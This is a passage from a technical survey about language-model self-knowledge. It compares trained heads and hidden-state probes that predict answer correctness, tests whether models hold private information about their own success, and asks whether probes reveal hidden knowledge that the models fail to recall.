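Kadavath and colleagues trained one head on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, supplying a missing word in a passage (LAMBADA) and writing Python functions. They tested both heads on all four tasks and on GSM8K, which neither head was trained on. The results below are for their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters, and use their usual cut-off of one half.

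| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On new trivia questions, the trivia head was well calibrated and good at separating known from unknown questions. Its results on arithmetic show that ranking can transfer to a new task when calibration doesn't. The head ranked sums almost as well as one trained on arithmetic, but its Brier score (lower is better) was more than four times as high. Sums may be easy to rank, though, because longer numbers make a problem look harder.

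On LAMBADA, the trivia head gave low scores to nearly everything. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always returning 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore have labeled most of these questions unknown, including many that the model got right. Training on four tasks fixed this, but on GSM8K it made the head overconfident instead of underconfident.

Transfer to new datasets remains difficult for newer models that reason at length. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, trained more than ten kinds of predictor, including a question-only head, on ten datasets and tested them on six others. They used six reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The best predictor, which classified the text of the whole reasoning trace, had an average AUROC of only 0.672.

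### What changes when the prompt contains the answer

When Kadavath and colleagues asked the model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the head gave it an 18% chance of answering correctly. The head had not been trained on questions with articles, but its estimate rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Its average estimate for TriviaQA questions also rose when they added a relevant article. Shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

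The head responded to the content of a prompt, not just its length. In a similar experiment with GSM8K problems, the estimate generally rose as Kadavath and colleagues revealed more of a correct solution. Wrong solutions led to lower estimates than correct ones but still partly misled the head. Hints from a different problem lowered the estimate.

These results show that the head estimates the model's chance of answering correctly given everything in the prompt. When the prompt includes the article, a model can answer "Idaho" without having learned the fact in training, so a high estimate doesn't mean that its weights store the answer. A researcher who wants to measure stored knowledge has to leave such material out of the prompt. The results also don't show that the head has learned anything specific to this model, because the same article would help almost any model.

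### Why a developer might want a head

Running a head takes little compute. Kadavath and colleagues needed 30 answers per question to measure sampling accuracy, but their head needs only one pass over the prompt, which the model has to make anyway. A head saves more compute when the model reasons at length. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 81 seconds per question when Qwen 3.5 4B reasoned before answering MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Their probe adds a single dot product, which takes no measurable time.

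An early prediction also lets the developer switch to a different model size. Alkiek and colleagues built a system that tries four sizes of one model, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and skips any size that the probe predicts will fail. Without this step, accuracy on MedQA fell by 6.3 percentage points at a similar speed.

But the prediction has to be good enough to act on. When the system had only one model, which could answer directly or reason first, tuning set the cut-off for skipping to zero on all three benchmarks, so the system never used the early prediction. On MedQA, the early probe had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.83 for an answer probe, which can only run once the model has answered.

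Training a head doesn't have to change the model's answers. *IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) adds a special token after the prompt and trains a small set of extra weights that act only at that token. The model then generates its answer from the original prompt, without the token. For Qwen3 8B, this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.90, 14 points higher than DeBERTa, a smaller language model trained to classify the prompts. The researchers used the predictor to decide which prompts to send to a larger model, which reduced the larger model's share of prompts by up to half at the same reliability. They measured reliability by assuming that the larger model never fails.

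Heads may also combine cues that a model doesn't express when asked. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) used no training. They asked models whether they could answer a question and read the probability of "Yes". For Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, that probability had an AUROC of 0.65 on TriviaQA and only 0.53 on GSM8K. Averaging the signal over layers and token positions did not improve the TriviaQA result.

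Trained predictors have done much better on other models and tasks. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe on Qwen3 4B's hidden states to predict whether the model's first attempt at a programming task would be correct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 tasks, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. It still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states, so it used other cues as well.

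A useful predictor of factual recall has to do more than recognize a familiar name. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, collected facts about football players, films, cities and songs. For about half of the 3,669 subjects, Gemma 2 2B could recall some of the facts but not others. Their linear probes predicted recall with an AUROC of about 0.90 on both Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

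The labels probably made this task easier. A fact counted as known if more of the answer's tokens ranked in the model's top 500 than in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. The rule leaves out facts whose tokens all fall between the two bands. It can also count a fact as known when the model would almost never give the answer, because a token ranked 400th has a very low probability.

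### Does the head predict this model or any model?

A head can be accurate for different reasons. It may have learned which questions are hard for models in general (shared difficulty). It may have learned the model's track record, such as doing well in chemistry and badly in sport, which an outsider could also learn from the same graded answers. Or it may use private information that exists only in the model's hidden states, such as a sign that the model has retrieved a particular fact. If heads use only shared difficulty and track records, they need no access to the model, and their accuracy isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

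A natural test of a head is to compare it with a classifier that sees only the question's text. Alkiek and colleagues trained such a classifier from ModernBERT, a small language model. On MedQA, it had an AUROC of 0.53, against 0.63 for a probe on the hidden state of the model being tested. On a set of general reasoning tasks, the figures were 0.74 and 0.81. They conclude that the hidden state reflects both the question's difficulty and what that model knows.

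But a small classifier may understand the questions less well than the model does. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, even a classifier using word counts matched the probe at the first layer where the probe became informative. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a related test, made 48 tokens into a model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer. Hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies. A fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the same text better than the word-frequency classifier did, and the hidden states did not outperform every text-based predictor. A fair comparison therefore needs an outside predictor about as capable as the model itself.

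Kadavath and colleagues recognized the problem and compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. The TriviaQA test set had 650 questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B did. A's head gave an average score of 0.463 to the first group and 0.408 to the second, while B's head gave 0.409 and 0.477. The heads had therefore learned something besides shared difficulty, but the differences were small, and track records could explain them.

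Their second experiment separated track records from private information. They trained heads on each model's graded answers, starting once from A and once from B. A head predicting B's success had an AUROC of 0.872 when it started from B and 0.846 when it started from A. For A's success, both starting points gave 0.863, so the evidence for private information was mixed.

*Generalized Correctness Models* reports a larger comparison with a more negative result. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether each of the two models would answer it correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

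These accuracy figures don't reveal much, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly. Always predicting success would be about as accurate. AUROC is more informative here because a constant prediction scores only 0.5:

| Model whose success is predicted | Prediction by Qwen2.5 72B | Prediction by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.753 | 0.747 |

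Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did. If self-knowledge mattered more than general ability, Llama should have been the better predictor of its own success. The two self-predictions in the table average 0.755 and the two cross-predictions 0.743, which hints at a self-advantage, but with about 3,500 test questions the difference could be noise. Among smaller models, Qwen3 8B predicted Qwen2.5 7B's success better than Qwen2.5 7B itself did (0.751 against 0.719).

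The researchers also trained a single Qwen3 8B predictor on the records of eight models. Given only the questions, it was about two percentage points more accurate than predictors each trained on one model's records. They conclude that predicting correctness is a general skill that a predictor learns from past results and doesn't depend on introspection.

### Testing only where the models differ

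In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons can hide private information because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of math problems (MATH and GSM1K).

For each target model, linear probes learned to predict whether its greedy answer would be right. One probe used the target's own hidden states at the end of the question. The others used another model's hidden states for the same question. All the probes were trained on the target's graded answers, so those that used another model's hidden states also had information about which questions the target had answered correctly.

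On the full test sets, the probes on a model's own states had no consistent advantage. Gemma's probes did somewhat better on factual questions, but its states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so they may simply represent the questions better.

Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so signs that one model will succeed also help predict whether another will. To remove this advantage, Ashuach and colleagues also tested the probes on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. In an invented example of the effect, both probes predict whether model A will be right on each of ten questions.

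| Questions | Model A | Model B | Probe on A's states | Probe on B's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 to 8 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | Right | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | Wrong | Right | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Model A gets five questions right and five wrong, which gives 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probe on A's states ranks all 25 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. The probe on B's states misranks only the pair of questions 9 and 10, so its AUROC is 0.96. The probes look almost equally good on the full set, but on the disagreement subset, questions 9 and 10, the probe on A's states scores 1 and the probe on B's states scores 0.

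Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all kinds of questions and used the disagreement subset only for testing. In that subset, model A is right exactly when model B is wrong, so a probe trained only on those questions could predict A's successes by learning to detect B's failures, without using any information about what A knows.

On the factual questions, the probe on a model's own states beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%. This isn't five percentage points of accuracy. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own states close:

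(own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC).

A further analysis added the larger Qwen3 32B as an outside source. The advantage for the three original models was then 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, or about 3% to 7% of the remaining distance. It was statistically significant in seven of the nine combinations.

The absolute scores were low. The published differences and percentages imply that the probes on a model's own states had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, averaged over layers. At the best layers, they reached about 0.53 to 0.59. So the models' states contain some private information, but it barely helped these probes predict which disputed questions a model would get right.

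The subset may also exaggerate the advantage. A probe on B's states learns from the full data that signs of B's success predict A's success, which is misleading on every disputed question. In the invented example, the outside probe scores 0 on the subset, while an uninformative probe would score 0.5. The real outside probes scored about 0.48 to 0.56, so the effect was probably modest.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't come merely from the disputed questions being harder, because outside probes lost more accuracy on them than the models' own probes did. Misleading signals about the outside model's success would produce the same pattern. But those signals would themselves be private information, so the result is still evidence that private information exists, even if it doesn't support the measured size of the advantage.

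### Why facts and mathematics differ

For factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became consistently positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the network, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects the retrieval of facts from memory. Two models can process the same question equally well even if only one has learned the fact.

They found no consistent advantage in mathematics. On GSM1K, the outside probes did better at most layers, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of these problems. The result for MATH is more reliable because it is based on more than 2,500 disagreements per pair. The researchers suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mainly on its structure, which every model can detect.

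*LLMs Encode Their Failures* used probes and found a "model-specific" difficulty in mathematics that differed from human judgments. But comparing a model with people can't show whether another model could have made the same prediction, because a problem can be harder for language models than for people and still be equally hard for most language models.

Even for facts, much of what a probe detects may be familiarity with the subject. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with the words "This text discusses" followed by a list of the question's names and nouns. Probes trained on the hidden states for these sentences kept 54% to 75% of their AUROC above chance on the three factual datasets, but fell to chance on GSM1K. Such a list often doesn't specify what the question asks, so these probes must have relied largely on the topic.

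How much private information could help also depends on how much models differ. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a way to estimate this for behavior in general. Let r be the correlation between one model's behavior and the average behavior of other models across situations, and let c be the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. Then 1 − (r/c)² estimates the share of reliable variation that is specific to the model. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is 21%. This share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add, because the model may be unable to report some of the differences.

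### What a head's "known" means

When a head labels a question known, it predicts that this model, with this kind of prompt, usually succeeds on questions that look like this one. The prediction can be accurate over a whole benchmark without any private information. Suppose a predictor relies only on shared difficulty and so gives two models the same label for every question. If the models both succeed or both fail on 80% of questions, the predictor is wrong about exactly one of them on each of the other 20%. Its average accuracy for the two models is then 50% on those questions but can reach 90% overall.

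A head trained on one model's record can do better than this by learning the model's strengths and weaknesses, but it still averages over questions that it can't tell apart. If the model has learned an obscure fact, a question about that fact still looks like many others that the model gets wrong, so the head labels it unknown. The head also labels a question known when it asks for the one fact about a famous person that the model lacks. In the Halvensund example, the head returned 0.35 because the model usually fails on questions about small towns, although the model gave the right river in 53% of samples.

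More samples per training question would not solve this problem, because they would make each target more precise without helping the head distinguish new questions. Questions from other topics may help with calibration, as they did for Kadavath and colleagues, but they don't show which obscure facts a particular model has learned. A researcher could correct the label for Halvensund by sampling and grading the model's answers to that question, but would then have the model's sampling accuracy and not need the head's estimate.

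## The view that a model knows what its activations encode

An answer probe scores candidate answers, so it can identify the right one, which a trained knowledge head can't do. Researchers who favor internal criteria therefore consider the probe the better test. On their view, a model knows an answer if its activations distinguish that answer from the wrong ones, even if the model never gives it when asked.

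We already credit people with knowledge they can't recall at the moment. Someone who can't think of an actor's name but immediately picks it out of a list hasn't forgotten it. Psychologists call this the tip-of-the-tongue state, and Gekhman and colleagues ask in *Inside-Out* whether language models have a similar gap between what they know and what they can retrieve.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to detect false statements. Orgad and colleagues reported in 2024 that models sometimes encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues consider such findings only hints, because a model can recognize that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

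### Wrong answers without ignorance

The main argument for internal criteria is that an output depends on more than what the model has stored. A wrong answer can come from the way the model turns its scores into words, or from later training that changed how it responds.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give an extreme example. They showed Qwen3 0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each had one small change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

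The cause was a strong bias toward YES. The model answers NO only when the logit margin between YES and NO is below zero. The margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was far above zero for nearly all conclusions, valid or invalid. When Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off to a value chosen using other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81%. The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.89, so most of the "hidden" information was already in the output scores. This is one of several objections to treating probes as evidence of hidden knowledge.

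Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers worse without removing the facts. In one test from *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), exact-match accuracy on open-ended TriviaQA questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8% after fine-tuning. Accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions barely changed, and the first token of the right answer still ranked near the top. If the model had lost the facts, its multiple-choice accuracy should have fallen too. Exact matching may exaggerate the drop, though, because it also marks correct answers wrong when the model has learned to word them differently.

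### Knowledge as ranking right answers first

To compare internal and external tests fairly, Gekhman and colleagues needed a definition that applies to both. They start with a set of right and wrong candidate answers to a question and a score for each candidate. Every right answer forms a pair with every wrong one. Then

K = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher score) / (all pairs).

K is 1 if every right answer scores above every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. A tie counts as a failure. The full definition of K averages over all the ways to word the question, but the researchers used one wording per question to save computation.

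They also define full knowledge, K*, which is 1 if K is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. K* can therefore drop to 0 if a right answer scores below just one wrong answer, or if the grader mislabels a single candidate.

K resembles AUROC, but AUROC usually also compares answers to different questions. Suppose a score is high for every candidate answer to an easy question and low for every candidate answer to a hard one. If the candidates for easy questions include more right answers, the score will have a good AUROC over the whole dataset, even though it doesn't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. K compares only answers to the same question, so a score can't raise K just by separating easy questions from hard ones.

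K also depends on which score the researcher uses. An external score can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

average K for an internal score > highest average K for any external score + Δ,

where Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance.

For example, the question about the Volvo B58 had six candidate answers. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were right, and "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

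| Score | Wrong answers that "Volvo" beats | Wrong answers that "Volvo Buses" beats | K | K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 3 | 0 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0 |
| Answer probability, adjusted for length | 2 | 0 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0 |
| P(True) | 2 | 3 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 0 |
| Answer probe | 4 | 4 | 8/8 = 1 | 1 |

When answers are ranked by probability, "Volvo" ranks below only "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" has a probability so close to zero that it ranks below every other answer. The length adjustment takes the nth root of the probability of an n-token answer, so that longer answers aren't at a disadvantage. This raises "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114, just above "Volvo" at 0.110, so one fewer pair is ranked correctly. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" at 0.980, so that pair doesn't count as correct.

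The probe gets all eight pairs right, but one only narrowly, scoring "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065. If those two scores had been swapped, K would have been 0.875 and K* zero.

### How large the gap is

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. Each question asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. The researchers chose these four types because the answers are hard to guess and leave little room for dispute.

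For each question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model hadn't produced it. Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded each answer against the reference. The researchers checked 1,080 of these grades by hand and estimated that the grading was more than 99% accurate. Exact matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the right answers, depending on the type of question.

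The researchers trained the probe on pairs of answers to the same question, a correct greedy answer and a wrong sampled one. To get the wrong one, they sampled 200 more answers at a temperature of 2, which makes errors more likely, and picked an error at random. They trained a classifier on each layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of about 200 questions.

Because each question was paired with both a right and a wrong answer, a probe couldn't do well just by detecting whether the model knew the answer. That would have worked if the researchers had graded whatever the model produced, since most right answers would have come from questions it knew and most wrong ones from questions it didn't.

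The probe had a higher average K than any of the three external scores for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score. This is a relative difference, so an increase from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

P(True) was the best external score in every comparison, and it did so well for Llama that little hidden knowledge remained. Since P(True) comes from the model's output probabilities, any knowledge it detects isn't hidden under this definition. Its advantage over answer probability shows, without any look at activations, that models can recognize right answers they are unlikely to produce.

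The definition compares the probe with every possible external score, but a study can test only some of them, and a better one would reduce the measured gap. Researchers also disagree about what a probe detects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it says is true.

The probe was less useful for choosing answers. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right on average, and picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score got 23.7%. Even when the researchers made sure that the reference answer was among the candidates, the probe ranked a right answer first on only 32.0% of the questions.

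### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the added reference answer was the only right candidate. The probe ranked it above every wrong answer for about one in six of these questions (9% of all questions), although the model had never produced it. With 50 different wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the right answer first only about 2% of the time.

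The Volvo question isn't one of these cases, because the model did produce "Volvo", which is also right.

In a stricter count, Gekhman and colleagues found that 7.2% of the questions had no correct sampled answer, a calculated probability below 1% for the reference answer, and a K* of 1.

To see what 1,000 failures imply, suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability p on each attempt. The chance that it never appears in n independent samples is

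(1 − p)^n,

which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. For 1,000 samples, this gives:

| Probability of a right answer, p | Chance that it never appears in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

If an answer doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, its probability is probably below 0.3%, but it need not be close to zero. An answer with a probability of 0.1% would be missing from more than a third of such sets of samples. The difference between 0.1% and zero matters little to a user, but it matters a lot when asking what the model knows. If a model named someone's spouse by picking at random from the roughly 8.2 billion people in the world, it would be right about 0.00000001% of the time. A model that gives the right name 0.01% of the time does far better than that, even though 1,000 samples would usually miss it.

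Some answers really do have a tiny probability. "Volvo Buses" had a length-adjusted score of 0.001. If the answer has at least three tokens, as the other published scores suggest, its probability is at most a few in a billion, and a million samples would almost certainly not have included it.

Bad luck in sampling can't explain the drop from 9% to 7.2% between the table's two counts. The stricter count requires the answer to have a probability below 1%, but an answer with a probability of 1% or more would almost never be missing from 1,000 samples, so this requirement should have excluded hardly any questions. The two counts may differ in some other way, or the calculated probabilities may not exactly match how the model's answers were sampled.

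### Recognizing a fact before being able to state it

One reason a model might recognize an answer that it can't produce is that recognition involves fewer comparisons. Suppose a model scores the right answer above any particular wrong answer 90% of the time. It will then choose correctly between two such candidates 90% of the time, but to produce the answer, it has to score the right one above all the wrong ones. With 20 wrong answers and independent comparisons, it would do this only 12% of the time (0.9^20). Real comparisons aren't independent, because the right answer has the same score in all of them, so the true figure would be higher, but still well below 90%.

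In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this gap develops during training. They invented 150 facts so that the models couldn't have learned them before, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten wordings of each fact. The training data contained only statements. To test the models, they asked them either to give the answer or to judge whether a proposed answer was right.

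The judging test included both right and wrong proposals, so a model couldn't pass by accepting everything. All the models learned to judge proposed answers before they could give the answers themselves. In most models this gap later closed as training repeated the facts, but in the smallest Phi-4 model it remained at the end of training. The training loss fell steadily, so it didn't show when the gap opened or closed.

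The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in the larger models. The models had therefore kept part of what they had learned, although they would seem to have forgotten it if tested only on stating the facts.

In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the answer to each fact and continued training. The models began to give the new answer and stopped giving the old one, but they accepted both when asked to judge them. The training data contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. This is a problem for any test that counts acceptance as knowledge, because the model would seem to know two incompatible facts. K can avoid this problem only if the current answer scores higher than the old one.

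Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in commercial models. They asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of NBA games. For games from around 2013, the model gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Suppose the model separately judges a right score and a wrong score for the same game. If the two judgments are independent, it would accept only the right score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only the wrong score 2.4% of the time, both scores 9.6% of the time and neither 17.6% of the time.

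The gap seems to depend on how much was written about a fact. It closed earlier for stock prices, which many sources report, than for basketball scores, and it never fully closed for winning lottery numbers. Answers that were correct at another time were also harder to reject. When asked which song held a certain Billboard chart position in a given week, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were less likely to reject a song that held it a week earlier or later than they were to reject a random song from the top ten.

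### Stored facts that frontier models fail to recall

Researchers can't probe closed models, so *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines encoded facts by behavior. The team took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and showed each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right on at least one of the two tasks.

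The requirement for knowing a fact was stricter. Without the article's text, the model had to answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two questions followed the order of the original text, and two reversed it. For example, a model might have to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts when they had to answer immediately. The share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in Gemma 3 1B to 23% in Gemma 3 27B. Recall failures became more common with size because the larger models had encoded more facts that they could fail to recall.

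Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99% of the time, but would answer all four knowledge questions correctly only 66% of the time. In reality, a model that answers one question about a fact correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly, so the definitions probably account for less of the gap than this example suggests.

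Other comparisons don't depend on this asymmetry. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular. Among the facts it encoded, it could immediately recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. GPT-5 recalled fewer facts when the question reversed the order of the source text (74% against 83%), but in multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were generally no harder. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the association in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in one.

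Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models optimized for reasoning had encoded but couldn't immediately recall, compared with at most about 20% of facts that were not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve stored facts, though obscure facts may also be harder to work out from other knowledge.

It isn't obvious why reasoning should help a model answer a question like "Where did Oasis play their first show?", which has no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off. Reasoning increased the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 samples, and nearly doubled it for Qwen on SimpleQA Verified. So reasoning helped the models give right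 answers that were unlikely without it, as well as those that were already likely.

The first explanation is that generating more tokens gives the model more computation, whatever the tokens are. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, close to the 27.9% it reached with its real reasoning. Writing the phrase once helped less, and more repetition helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which the results got worse.

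The second explanation is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. One model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got it right after listing the kings in its reasoning. The researchers took the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning when the model had many attempts, and it helped more than meaningless text of a similar length.

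Recalling a false fact while reasoning can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the difference was smaller but remained.

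These results seem to conflict with those of Davidson and colleagues, who found that more reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve the models' answers. One possible reason is that remembering related facts may help a model recall a king's name, but probably not a lottery number or the closing price of a share. Davidson and colleagues also compared different levels of effort, rather than reasoning with no reasoning.

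Models trained to reason don't necessarily use reasoning well to recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding a cue to the prompt improved GPT-OSS-20B's recall by a little over one percentage point on two sets of factual questions.

Training can improve recall without any reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The researchers removed test questions about facts in the training data, so the models couldn't learn the tested answers from it. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google search questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%. The models made no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, where they had answered only about 4% to 5% of the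 questions correctly before training.

On Natural Questions, the trained models also correctly answered 6% to 13% of the questions that the original model had got wrong in all 128 samples. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence of deeply suppressed knowledge. But 128 failures are much weaker evidence than 1,000, since an answer with a probability of 1% would be missing from 128 samples 28% of the time. With 256 samples from each model, the original did nearly as well as the trained one. Many of these answers were therefore rare but could be found by ordinary sampling, unlike "Volvo Buses".

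Recall often seems to fail at the start of an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. But the token is also a hint. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris if told that its name starts with "P".

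To separate knowledge from guessing, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities. They gave the model the start of the right answer to one question, and then the start of the other question's answer. They chose pairs in which the model assigned about the same probability to both starts. If the start served only as a hint, the model should continue both with the same confidence. All four models in this test were more confident after the right start in 60% to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance.

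So the models recognized right starts, though not very reliably, and could rarely use this to find the answer on their own. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters for each answer and keep the continuation in which it was most confident. For two thirds of the questions, at least one continuation was right, but the model was usually more confident in its original wrong answer.

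## Whether a successful probe shows that the model knows

Critics of internal tests argue that a successful probe doesn't show that the model knows the answer. It shows that researchers can read the answer off the model's activations, but not that the model has it in a form it can use, or uses it when it responds. Similarly, a doctor can measure a patient's blood sugar, but that doesn't mean the patient knows the number.

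### What a probe learns from its labels

Because a probe learns from labeled examples, some of its success may come from the labels rather than from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that identify parts of speech. Hidden states usually preserve which word is at each position, so a flexible probe could memorize word labels, such as "noun" for "dog", and score well even if the model didn't represent parts of speech.

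To measure memorization, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The random labels follow no rule of grammar, so the probe has to memorize them. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the more flexible probe's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

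Control tasks have also drawn criticism. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, which uses random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments had suggested the opposite. The researchers question the assumption that hidden states can't help a probe learn random labels.

Memorizing individual facts is a smaller problem for answer probes, because researchers usually test them on facts that weren't in the probe's training data. But a probe can learn other things from its labels, such as where to put the cut-off or what right answers in a dataset tend to look like, and the model's own answers aren't adjusted using those labels. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), for example, probes trained to predict the right option were consistently more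 accurate than the models' own choices. The probes had learned from labeled questions, so the difference doesn't measure only what the models failed to express.

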